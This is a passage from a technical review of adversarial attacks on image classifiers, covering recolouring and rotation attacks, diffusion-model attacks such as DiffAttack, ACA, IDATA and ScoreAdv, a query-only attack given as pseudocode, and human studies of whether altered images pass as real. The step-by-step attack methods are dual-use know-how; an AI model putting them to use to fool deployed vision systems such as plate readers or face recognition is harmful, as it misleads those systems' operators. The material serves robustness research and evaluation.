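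Bhattad and colleagues computed targeted images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on two versions of the larger ResNet-152, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The most successful texture attack reached its target 22.3% of the time on the ordinary version and 6.9% on the adversarially trained one. For the most successful recolouring attack, the figures were 17.4% and 19.4%. Texture transfer adds fine detail, much as an additive attack does, whereas recolouring changes broad, smooth areas by large amounts. Adversarial training may therefore protect against edits that resemble small noise but not against others. A direct attack on the adversarially trained network would presumably succeed more often than these transferred ones.

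All these figures come from networks built between 2017 and 2020, so they are historical evidence about what norm-based training does, not measurements of current models. Newer models often train on far more images and more varied edits, and may cope much better. Their leaderboard scores don't show whether they do, because those scores are for norm-bounded noise. Finding out how the leading model of 2026 handles recoloured or tilted pictures requires testing it on them. A grid of 775 rotations and shifts takes only 775 runs of the model per image.

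### Training on the edits themselves

Training a network on a particular edit works fairly well as a defence against that edit. Hosseini and Poovendran added randomly recoloured images to the training set, which raised accuracy under their colour attack from 5.7% to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected the network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

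Engstrom and colleagues compared training on randomly rotated and shifted images with a harder method, which draws ten random rotations and shifts of each image and trains on the worst. The harder method takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, full grid | ImageNet, full grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| One random edit per image | 58.9% | 32.9% |
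| Worst of 10 random edits | 69.2% | 52.8% |

Training on random edits barely helped on ImageNet, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model is safe from rotations just because it was trained on some. Taking a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each test image raised the best results to about 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Training on one edit only partly helps with others, even closely related ones. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 already includes random crops, which act like small shifts. When the crops were removed, worst-case accuracy fell by 20 points under shifts, from 66.2% to 46.1%, but by only 6 points under rotations, from 24.7% to 18.3%. Networks trained on images whose empty corners were filled with black also lost significant accuracy when the corners of the test images were filled by mirroring, and vice versa.

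When Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD with a rotation and a shift, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the losses from PGD alone and from the rotation and shift alone. A model that passes separate noise and rotation tests can therefore still fail when an attacker uses both.

Training against attacks bounded by a learned perceptual distance protects better against attacks not used in training than training against attacks bounded by a pixel norm. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training gave some protection against recolouring and spatial distortion without using either in training.

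## Making semantic changes with diffusion models

Unlike most GANs, diffusion models can generate images of almost any subject, and an attacker can download a trained one, such as Stable Diffusion, and apply it to any photograph.

In these attacks, the attacker lets the diffusion model redraw the image in any way that fools the classifier, while trying to keep the changes slight. The attacker rarely specifies a particular edit, such as a new colour or pose. Such edits can still occur because there is no set limit on how much the pixels may change, but most are unintended.

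### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, the developer mixes photographs with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

Here x₀ is the photograph, t counts the noise steps, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Pixel values usually run from −1 to 1. At ᾱ_t = 0.96, the picture keeps 98% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 25 grey levels. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, it keeps 10% of its contrast and looks like static.

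The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction n̂ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n̂ ) / √ᾱ_t

This estimate is vague when there is a lot of noise, because many photographs could lie behind the same static. The sampler therefore moves to a slightly lower noise level and predicts again:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · n̂

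The DDIM sampler adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. The early, noisy steps set the layout and the objects, and the later ones fill in detail. An attack that uses only the last few steps therefore has less opportunity to redraw objects.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a latent, written z below, rather than on pixels. An encoder compresses each 8×8 block of the image into four numbers, so a 224×224 photograph with 150,528 values becomes a latent with 3,136. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

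A text prompt steers the drawing. The model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ñ = n̂(no prompt) + w · [ n̂(prompt) − n̂(no prompt) ]

When w is above 1, the picture matches the prompt more closely. For an attack on a photograph of a van, the prompt is usually just "van".

### Inverting a photograph

To edit an existing photograph, the attacker first needs a noisy latent from which the model will redraw it. DDIM inversion computes this latent by running the sampling step backwards from the clean latent, because starting from random noise would make the model fill in different details. Each backward step needs the noise prediction for a latent that hasn't been computed yet, so it uses the prediction for the current one, and the small errors add up. DiffAttack, a 2023 method, corrects them by adjusting the numbers that represent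 "no prompt" until the model reproduces the photograph.

The diffusion model's reproduction of a photograph is still not exact. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) passed photographs through their fine-tuned model without attacking them, and the average SSIM was 0.85. The classifiers' average error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.6%. An evaluator should run the same control, because part of the distortion measured after an attack comes from the reconstruction.

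### Searching for a latent

The commonest design resembles PGD, but it perturbs the noisy latent instead of the pixels:

1. Encode the photograph and invert it to a noisy latent z.
2. Denoise z, decode the result and run a surrogate classifier on the picture.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z.
4. Move z a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat from step 2.

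DiffAttack adds two terms to the loss, both based on attention maps inside the diffusion model. A cross-attention map records which parts of the picture respond to a word in the prompt. The attack spreads the map for the object's name evenly over the picture, because an object the diffusion model can no longer locate may also confuse other classifiers. A self-attention map records which parts of the picture the model relates to each other. The attack keeps these maps close to those of the original, which tends to preserve the layout but not necessarily texture or small details.

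The Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA), also from 2023, limits how far the noisy latent may move. Its main practical contribution is to reduce the memory needed for step 3. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a great deal of memory. ACA instead takes the gradient at the finished latent, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result in place of the true gradient at z.

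Jiang and colleagues' method, adversary preference alignment (APA), has two stages. They first fine-tune a small set of extra weights (LoRA) on the photograph under attack, so that the model tends to reproduce it even from a perturbed latent. Then they search for an adversarial latent, changing each value by 0.04 in each of ten rounds and by no more than 0.4 in total. They also add classifier gradients during denoising, and average the search gradient over partly denoised versions of the picture so that the attack doesn't fit one surrogate too closely. One version (APA-SG) uses ACA's shortcut, while the other (APA-GC) computes the full gradient but saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

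Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, deal with memory by making each denoising step exactly reversible. They keep two copies of the latent and update them in turn, using noise predicted from the other copy. In simplified form, a step is

z₁′ = a · z₁ + b · n̂(z₂)

Since z₂ hasn't changed yet, the computer can recover z₁ as (z₁′ − b · n̂(z₂)) / a. It can therefore recompute earlier latents during the gradient calculation instead of storing them.

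IDATA also uses a wavelet transform to split the latent into a coarse part and a fine part, and changes only the coarse part. For a 224×224 photograph, each coarse value covers roughly 16×16 pixels. A penalty on LPIPS, the learned distance described earlier, discourages visible differences, but the attack can exceed any particular LPIPS value if that lowers the total loss.

### Steering each denoising step

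In a second family of attacks, the diffusion model generates an image of the correct class while the attacker steers it towards the wrong label during denoising, instead of searching for a starting latent. AdvDiff (2024) does this by adding the classifier's gradient, and AdvDiffuser (2023) by adding PGD perturbations. Each PGD perturbation can have its own norm limit, but later denoising steps transform the perturbed image, so the final image has no such limit.

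Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the following steps:

1. Start from random noise and take one denoising step, guided by the correct label y.
2. Add σ_t² · s · ∇ log p(target label | x), the gradient of the attacked classifier's log-probability for the target label. The strength s is 0.3, and σ_t² makes the push smaller as the noise falls.
3. If the picture should resemble a particular photograph, add noise to that photograph to match the current step and blend it in.
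4. After the last step, add noise to the finished picture, push it towards the target label and start again. Huang and Tang use three rounds.

The blend in step 3 relies on a saliency map m, which marks the regions that most raise the classifier's score for the correct label:

new picture = m ⊙ noised photograph + (1 − m) ⊙ generated picture

The last blend copies the photograph exactly where m is 1, but nothing ties the picture to the photograph where m is 0. The map therefore protects the main object only to the extent that the classifier relied on it. If the classifier recognises a ship mostly from the sea around it, the map may protect the sea and leave the ship free to change.

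AdvDiff has no reference photograph at all, so its pictures need a label test, like those of the GAN attacks.

### Perturbing the pixels, then denoising

Diff-PGD (2023) stays closest to an additive attack. It keeps a pixel perturbation within an L-infinity limit, but computes the loss on a denoised copy of the image. In each round, the attacker adds moderate noise to the perturbed image, denoises it, runs the classifier on the result and backpropagates the gradient to the pixels. The attacker then projects the perturbation back within the limit, as usual. The attacker releases the denoised copy, which looks more natural because the denoiser has removed grain that is unusual in photographs.

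The budget covers only the image that goes into the denoiser, so the main limit on the released image is the number of noise steps. With noise of 25 grey levels, strong outlines survive and the model can redraw only faint detail. With much heavier noise, it can redraw the objects as well.

### Attacking with queries alone

The attacks so far need gradients, either from the target or from a surrogate. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, need only the target's output probabilities. Their basic version inverts the photograph over the last five of 20 steps, then alternates between searching and denoising:

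```
z = encode(photograph)
z = invert(z, steps = 5)
z = z + search(z)
repeat 5 times:
    noise = predict_noise(z, original label)
    z = denoise_one_step(z, noise)
    z = z + search(z)
return decode(z)
```

The search replaces the gradient with an estimate. Let S(z) be the log-probability that the target gives to the leading wrong label for the decoded picture. In the most effective version, the attacker adds small random arrays u₁, …, u_q to the latent, sends each decoded picture to the target and computes

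g = (1 / qη) · Σ [ S(z + ηu_k) − S(z) ] · u_k

where η is the size of the trial change. Arrays that raise S count positively and those that lower it count negatively. The attacker then moves every latent value up or down according to the sign of g, staying within 0.1 of where that search began. A search stops early if the target misclassifies the picture, but the denoising continues. With at most 60 queries per search, six searches cost up to 360.

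Chen and colleagues' attack can also steer the picture towards a wrong class. At every step, it finds the wrong label that the target model ranks highest, such as "wolf" for a husky, and adds the difference that the word "wolf" makes to the noise prediction. With this steering alone, ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of the pictures correctly. The latent search alone cut accuracy to 20.8%, and the two together cut it to 14.2%, so most of the attack's strength came from the latent search rather than from adding features of another class.

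An attacker who sees only the label has a much harder task. Latent-HSJA, the label-only attack in the same study, left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. More queries made the attack weaker because they moved the images closer to the originals, and rounding to 8 bits then restored many of the original labels.

### What replaces the pixel budget

| Attack | What limits the change | What can still change |
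|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | Self-attention maps, few noise steps | Texture and small details |
| ACA | Bound on the noisy latent | Objects and background |
| APA | Bound on the noisy latent, fine-tuning on the photograph | Background and texture |
| IDATA | Coarse part of the latent only, LPIPS penalty | Broad shading, whatever LPIPS misses |
| AdvDiff | The intended label | The whole picture |
| ScoreAdv | Saliency map | Regions the map leaves out |
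| Diff-PGD | Pixel budget before denoising, few noise steps | Whatever the denoiser redraws |
| Query-based latent attack | Bound on each search, few noise steps | Lettering and fine texture |

None of these limits gives a guarantee like the one an L-infinity budget gives for PSNR. Attackers write a latent bound in the same notation, but the denoising steps and the decoder can shrink or magnify a latent change before it reaches the picture. When Jiang and colleagues added minor noise to an inverted latent, the picture no longer matched the original. After they fine-tuned the model on the photograph, the picture stayed close to the original even with noise in the latent. The effect of a latent change therefore depends on the model's weights as well as the size of the change.

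Papers also differ in what their latent bounds cover. Chen and colleagues apply their limit of 0.1 to each of six searches, so the allowed changes sum to 0.6 before the denoising steps transform them. When they used all 360 queries on a single search with the same limit, ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5% instead of 21.8%. Comparing two attacks "at ε = 0.1" therefore requires knowing how often each one applies the bound, and at which step.

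For this reason, an evaluator who uses a diffusion attack should measure the PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS of each finished picture against the original, as well as the largest change to any pixel value. These results apply only to the pictures measured and don't guarantee that later ones will be similar.

### Comparison with additive attacks

Papers on diffusion attacks usually include a few additive attacks as baselines. Common choices are DI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM, which are multi-step variants of FGSM that change the input or the gradient so that the perturbation transfers better. Most tests use 1,000 ImageNet photographs and about ten target models, including convolutional networks and transformers.

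Huang and Tang computed attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on nine other models. The last three columns show the attacked images' average scores for similarity to the original.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Nine other models | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 23.8% | 23.9 dB | 0.654 | 0.276 |
| S²I-FGSM | 95.7% | 28.2% | 29.8 dB | 0.830 | 0.158 |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.6% | 27.5 dB | 0.655 | 0.169 |
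| AdvDiffuser | 91.4% | 45.6% | 30.1 dB | 0.830 | 0.137 |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% | 30.8 dB | 0.832 | 0.124 |

ScoreAdv transferred to other models about twice as often as PGD, and its pictures were much closer to the originals. The PGD baseline is suspect, though, because its reported PSNR is below 24.0 dB, the lowest value a budget of 16/255 allows. Huang and Tang either used a larger budget without stating it or computed the PSNR on a different scale. S²I-FGSM is a fairer comparison. Its SSIM is almost identical to ScoreAdv's and its PSNR is only 1 dB lower, yet it transferred far less often.

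An attacker can also combine several additive techniques. In a separate test in the same paper, a combination of four fooled Inception-v3 51.3% of the time, a vision transformer 44.8% of the time and an MLP-Mixer 64.3% of the time. ScoreAdv's figures were 46.7%, 40.1% and 65.3%. In this test, the diffusion-based attack transferred about as well as the additive one but had higher image fidelity, with an SSIM of 0.83 compared with 0.68.

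ScoreAdv's PSNR of 30.8 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels per pixel, similar to an FGSM attack at 8/255. So an "unrestricted" attack can produce images whose pixels are, on average, very close to the originals, although a few may change a lot.

Pan and colleagues' comparison is useful because the LPIPS distances are mostly similar. The table gives the average success on models other than the surrogate, with LPIPS in brackets. Their published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate, so that row is recalculated from the other ten models.

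| Surrogate | DI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.5% (0.143) | 48.7% (0.136) | 62.7% (0.133) |
| Inception-v3 | 26.4% (0.131) | 32.6% (0.137) | 37.6% (0.129) |
| Swin-B | 45.8% (0.138) | 55.1% (0.358) | 65.0% (0.128) |
| Mixer-B | 30.9% (0.158) | 25.4% (0.147) | 56.6% (below 0.14) |

IDATA did better with every surrogate, but its lead over the better additive attack ranged from 5 percentage points on Inception-v3 to 26 on Mixer-B. Results from a single surrogate could therefore make the advantage look small or large. The success rates also include photographs that the models misclassified without any alteration, which averaged 10.6%.

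Chen and colleagues report the average accuracy of eleven target models under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. They measure image quality with FID, which compares the feature statistics of a whole set of images with those of a reference set. A lower FID is better, and the unaltered photographs score 57.8.

| Attack | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 44.3% | 94.0 |
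| S²I-FGSM | 41.9% | 77.2 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Query-based, 360 queries | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Query-based, 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 |

Here DiffAttack was only 2.5 points stronger than S²I-FGSM, whereas Huang and Tang reported a 17-point lead. The two papers average over different surrogates, and the baselines probably used different settings. Published leads over additive attacks may partly reflect such differences, and they are especially hard to interpret when the additive attack's budget is not reported.

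The query-based rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because the other attacks had no access to the target. The table also has no additive attack that uses queries, such as Square, so it can't separate the benefit of the diffusion model from that of the queries.

Diffusion attacks also transfer to other models better than the older colour edits do. Jiang and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA-GC succeeded against nine other models 88.0% of the time on average, ACA 59.5% and a version of Diff-PGD 57.5%. The hue and saturation shift averaged 36.4%, and recolouring by a network averaged 32.0%.

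### Purified images and robust models

Purification, which denoises an image before classifying it, removes additive noise more easily than changes made by a diffusion model. In Huang and Tang's tests on Inception-v3, it lowered PGD's success rate from 94.2% to 43.0%, but ScoreAdv's only from 93.4% to 74.7%. Pan and colleagues found a larger contrast on Mixer-B, where DI-FGSM's success rate fell by 52 points and IDATA's by 7. This is probably because a diffusion model has already generated or denoised the diffusion attacks' images, so a second one has little to remove. A wrong label that survives denoising is therefore not evidence that a diffusion attack has changed the image's content.

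Results on adversarially trained models depend heavily on which models researchers test. Several papers use a group of Inception networks trained with methods published around 2018. Chen and colleagues cut the average accuracy of four such networks from 83.2% to 9.6%. Jiang and colleagues also included a vision transformer adversarially trained with a method from 2023. Images made with APA-GC on an ordinary transformer fooled one of the Inception networks 72.5% of the time but the newer model only 42.1% of the time. The simple hue and saturation shift fooled the newer model almost as often, at 38.9%, while Diff-PGD fooled it 19.7% of the time. This ordering is consistent with the earlier transfer results for texture and colour edits.

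### Computing cost

PGD needs one gradient of the classifier per step. A diffusion attack also runs the much larger diffusion model, usually many times per image. ScoreAdv's settings, three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps with two noise predictions per step, imply 6,000 predictions per image. IDATA runs 20 rounds of 20 denoising steps, also with two predictions per step, for a total of 800, not counting the gradient calculation.

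Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Reversible steps cut IDATA's peak memory use from 37.9 GB, more than most consumer graphics cards have, to 13.1 GB. The average success rate barely changed (67.1% and 67.3%).

The query-based attack doesn't backpropagate through the diffusion model during its search. Chen and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per image with 360 queries on an NVIDIA L40, so 1,000 images would take nearly three hours. Searching only at the first noisy latent took 46 to 56 seconds per image, because each query required running all the remaining denoising steps.

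### The trade between success and fidelity

The easiest way to make a classifier fail is to change the image more, so every method has a setting that trades fidelity for attack success. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing their two stages with a single loss that combined both aims. As they raised the weight on similarity, SSIM rose and attack success fell. With a low weight, the search fooled the classifier by degrading the image.

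An attack's effect on image fidelity depends on what the attacker changes as well as on the attack's strength. Jiang and colleagues also searched over the numbers that encode the prompt, leaving the latent unchanged. Average success on the other models fell from 88.0% to 62.1%, but LPIPS improved from 0.23 to 0.09, and SSIM rose from 0.69 to 0.82, close to the 0.85 of the reconstruction without an attack. The weaker attack may be the better test for an evaluator who cares about fidelity.

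IDATA's restriction to coarse changes also trades a little attack success for better image quality. Pan and colleagues say that the restriction improves transfer, but in their own test of the separate components, adding it to the reversible version lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, while LPIPS improved from 0.159 to 0.138.

In Chen's attack, the push towards a competing class makes the attack more successful but adds visible features of that class to the image. At the stronger of two settings, the push lowered the targets' average accuracy by 6 to 15 points, depending on the search method, and raised FID by 5 to 9. The attacker can instead search for a small change to the prompt's encoding, which raised FID by at most 0.7 but needs up to 61 extra queries per step. With the best search method, using those extra queries to search the latent worked better, giving an accuracy of 12.1%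 compared with 15.4% for the prompt search.

Pushing an image towards another class also risks making its label wrong, as copying hyena spots did in the texture attack. ScoreAdv's attack on face recognition carries the same risk, because it steers a face towards a target person. Attacks computed on one recognition network succeeded against another, FaceNet, 83.9% of the time on a standard set of faces, compared with 26.3% for the best rival attack. Huang and Tang didn't ask people whether the altered faces looked like the target, so the successes may include faces that really had come to resemble that person.

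### Redrawn objects and altered number plates

Average scores don't show how these methods fail on individual images. In examples from Chen and colleagues, ACA added a second aircraft to a picture and redrew the surroundings of a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. APA kept the layout but distorted a brick wall and left marks like scribbles on a racetrack. DiffAttack stayed close to the originals, but its attack was weaker. Chen and colleagues, who developed a rival method, chose these few examples, but Jiang and colleagues also report that ACA disrupts the structure of the original.

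A picture with a second aircraft added would still pass a label test, but its correct aircraft count would change. This matters when an evaluator tests a captioning model or an object detector.

Chen's own attack mainly altered fine textures, including a number plate. Small lettering is particularly vulnerable because the encoder stores each 8×8 block of pixels as only four numbers. If the characters on a plate are six pixels high, each one is encoded in about four numbers, and the decoder produces something that looks like lettering but may spell something else. This hardly matters for a classifier whose answer is "van", but it changes the right answer for a system that reads plates.

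Denoising tends to remove grain and faint detail, while Pan and colleagues found that four rival diffusion attacks over-sharpened their pictures, including one of a steamed bun. Both changes lower fidelity, but an over-sharpened bun or a smoothed road may still look natural.

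## Judging whether a generated image passes as unmodified

Colour edits and diffusion attacks don't guarantee a minimum similarity to the original, so evaluators have to test the finished images, and testing naturalness requires asking people. Researchers often skip this step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey that catalogues fifty papers, compares diffusion-based attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, evasion of defences and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is), but not by human ratings.

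*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines what an unrestricted attack has to achieve and reports that none of six published attacks passed when tested on 346 people.

### A definition that people can test

Suppose a photograph x has exactly one correct label, and the attacked model f gives that label. An attack turns x into x′ by a method with no norm limit on the pixels. By the definition of Fazlija and colleagues, x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

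- **Same human label:** the label people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
- **Wrong model label:** f gives x′ some other label.
- **Similar realness:** people rate x′ about as real as original photographs, so that |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

R is one person's rating, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), E is the average, and Δ is the tolerance, set at 0.2.

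The definition requires an image to keep its label and look natural, but not to stay faithful to the original, so an attack may change a car's color if the result still passes as an ordinary photograph. The definition includes attacks that bound the latent, such as ACA, but excludes images generated from scratch, such as Song's GAN digits, because they have no original image x.

Under the opening assumption, an attack doesn't count as a success if the model had already misclassified the image or if the image shows two objects. If a photograph shows a teddy bear in a cradle, for example, a model that switches from one label to the other is still right.

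Comparing x′ with the dataset's photographs rather than an ideal photograph also makes the test fairer. Many ImageNet pictures have low resolution and odd lighting, and an altered picture that keeps these faults should not score lower for them.

In practice, researchers apply the realness condition to an attack's average score, which can hide bad images. If real photographs average 0.9, every rater could give −2 to about 7% of an attack's images and the attack's average would still be within 0.2 of that, provided the rest averaged 0.9. The condition also rejects an attack whose images average over 0.2 higher than the originals, although looking more real would hardly be a drawback for an attacker.

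### Testing for equivalence

A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that altered images pass as real, because a study with very few participants can easily miss a difference that people do notice. In most experiments, researchers look for a difference between two groups. Those who want to show that an attack is imperceptible hope to find none, so they have less incentive to recruit more people.

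An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attack. Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. The procedure that Fazlija and colleagues use, two one-sided tests (TOST), tries to rule out that D is 0.2 or more, and separately that D is −0.2 or less. The attack passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. With a reasonably large sample, this amounts to computing the 90% confidence interval

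D ± 1.645 × standard error

and checking that all of it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. These invented results show how the answer can differ from that of an ordinary test:

| D | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No difference found | Passed |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.31 | No difference found | Not passed |
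| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Difference found | Passed |

A difference can be statistically significant but still small enough to pass an equivalence test. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people a warped image beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped image in 47.0% of 2,740 trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell. If the trials are independent, the standard error is about one point, so the shortfall is statistically significant. But the 90% interval runs from about 45.4% to 48.6%, so the warps would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the warped images are "almost indistinguishable" from the originals, but that depends on the tolerance, which researchers should fix before collecting data.

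Fazlija and colleagues based their tolerance of 0.2 on the ratings of real photographs in their first three experiments. For each experiment, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and recorded each group's average rating. In the most variable experiment, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an overall value of 0.92, so a tolerance of 0.2 just covers the fluctuation. It therefore measures sampling noise and is little help in judging how much suspicion an attacker could risk, which depends on who will look at the picture and why.

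### How the study ran

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at L-infinity 4/255. They applied each attack to the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, choosing ones that the model classified correctly with high confidence and removing any with watermarks, filters or other visible editing. They tested each attack in a separate experiment with 50 to 74 usable participants, recruited online and paid about £9 an hour.

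Each participant went through the following steps:

1. Identify the digit, or its absence, in five colour-vision plates without a mistake.
2. Read about common signs of editing, such as unnatural colours, noise and overly sharp edges, then pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs.
3. Rate 106 images one at a time from −2 to +2. Fifty were real photographs, 50 were altered images that had fooled the model, and six checked attention.

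Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 produced usable ratings after screening. Everyone invited had declared normal colour vision, but 17 failed the colour test, some probably because they hadn't read the instructions.

The software drew the images at random, so a participant might see both versions of a photograph or only one. Participants had no time limit and typically spent six to eight seconds on each image. They knew to look for editing, and half of the images they saw were altered. The results therefore apply to careful, suspicious viewers, who will notice more than someone scrolling past a picture.

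### Six attacks, six failures

In the results, "SemAdv" refers to Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which shifts hue and saturation. Fazlija and colleagues also call it "SemanticAdv", but it is unrelated to the face-editing attack of that name by Qiu and colleagues, which the study did not include.

Natural Color Fool (NCF, 2022) recolours each region of an image with colours typical of that kind of region. AdvPP (2024) samples from a diffusion model constrained by the original photograph. "cAdv" is the recolouring attack of Bhattad and colleagues.

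| Attack | Success against the model | Altered images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift ("SemAdv") | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every difference is at least five times the tolerance of 0.2. For every attack, the p-value for ruling out a difference of 0.2 or more was 1.000. A failed equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that two averages differ, but here the evidence is strong, because the p-value for the opposite claim, that the difference exceeds 0.2, is one minus 1.000, or practically zero.

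AdvPP's images came closest to passing as unmodified, but the attack fooled the model on only 8.1% of the photographs. Raters saw only successful images, so AdvPP's 241 were probably the ones where a slight change was enough. Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than eleven times as many photographs, but raters were close to certain that its images were modified. Among the other attacks, a lower success rate didn't always mean a less noticeable change. ACA succeeded three times as often as the hue and saturation shift but received a similar rating.

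The ratings of real photographs also varied between experiments, although all the experiments drew on the same collection. Real photographs averaged 1.03 when shown alongside Natural Color Fool's garish colours and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's subtler changes. People also took longer over each image in the AdvPP experiment. Subtle alterations seem to make viewers doubt genuine pictures. An altered image's score therefore means little without the score of the real images from the same session, and it is better to report the difference between the two.

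In an appendix, Fazlija and colleagues add a seventh experiment, with 50 more people, on the attack GA-DMI-FSA. This attack computes its images on a group of surrogate models and relies on those images also fooling the target model. Its altered images averaged −0.52 and the real ones 0.49, a slightly smaller difference than AdvPP's. GA-DMI-FSA also failed the equivalence test. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the target.

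The experiments don't test the whole definition, because nobody asked the raters what the images showed. This matters most for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object drawn abstractly. Some of its successes may be images that people would also label differently.

### Automatic measures and GPT-4o

Human ratings cost about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues checked whether software could replace them. They ranked the attacks on each of eight measures, gave five points for first place down to zero for last, and added up the points. Seven measures compare the features of a whole set of altered images with those of real ones. The eighth, TOPIQ, uses a neural network to compare each altered image with its original.

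They also correlated 15 measures of this second kind with the ratings of individual images. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every image, following much the same instructions as the participants. In the table, "caught" means GPT-4o gave an altered image a negative rating. The number of human ratings per image is calculated from the size of each experiment.

| Attack | Human rating | Points, out of 40 | TOPIQ correlation | Human ratings per image | Caught by GPT-4o |
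|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 21 | 0.46 | 8.8 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 19 | −0.06 | 3.4 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 31 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 0.10 | 10.4 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 61.4% |

The combined score ranked Natural Color Fool, the attack people spotted most easily, first by a wide margin and AdvPP fifth. The number of images in each set may partly explain this. The Fréchet distance, one of the measures in the score, tends to be higher for small sets, and it ranged from 147 for Natural Color Fool's roughly 2,700 images to 1,865 for AdvPP's 241. Evaluators comparing attacks on such a measure should use the same number of images for each, and preferably the same photographs.

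In Fazlija's study, TOPIQ was the most consistent of the 15 measures, which included PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and MAD, yet its correlation with people's ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. MAD did far better in Fezza's study of additive attacks, but viewers there saw each image beside its original, while Fazlija's viewers judged naturalness without the original. Giving an umbrella a well-chosen new colour lowers fidelity but leaves the image looking natural, so a low correlation with naturalness ratings doesn't mean that these measures are poor at measuring fidelity.

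The images from Natural Color Fool, ACA and DiffAttack had about two ratings each, so much of the variation between images also comes from disagreement between raters, which lowers any correlation. This can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP's images had ten ratings each and the correlation was still 0.10.

A single measure can badly mislead when an attack edits colour. Jiang and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.98 for cAdv, the highest of the attacks they compared, although their images came from an ordinary network rather than a robust one. Researchers often compute SSIM on brightness alone, and cAdv changes colours while holding lightness fixed. If Jiang and colleagues did this, their score could not reflect most of the change.

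GPT-4o caught about nine in ten altered images for four attacks and accepted 95.8% of the real photographs. But it missed most of AdvPP's images, rating them +0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52. It is therefore useful for rejecting an obviously visible attack before paying for a human panel, and it costs about $5 for the full set of photographs. A pass from GPT-4o is weak evidence that an image looks unmodified, because the images it misses are also the hardest for people to detect. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

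### How far the robust model explains the failures

An attack has to change a picture more to fool an adversarially trained model. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) likewise reports that additive noise leaves visible artefacts when the network is robust and the attack has to succeed reliably. Success rates show how much harder the task was. Jiang and colleagues ran four of the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with different photographs.

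| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.0% | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| ACA | 88.3% | 42.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 91.4% | 92.2% |
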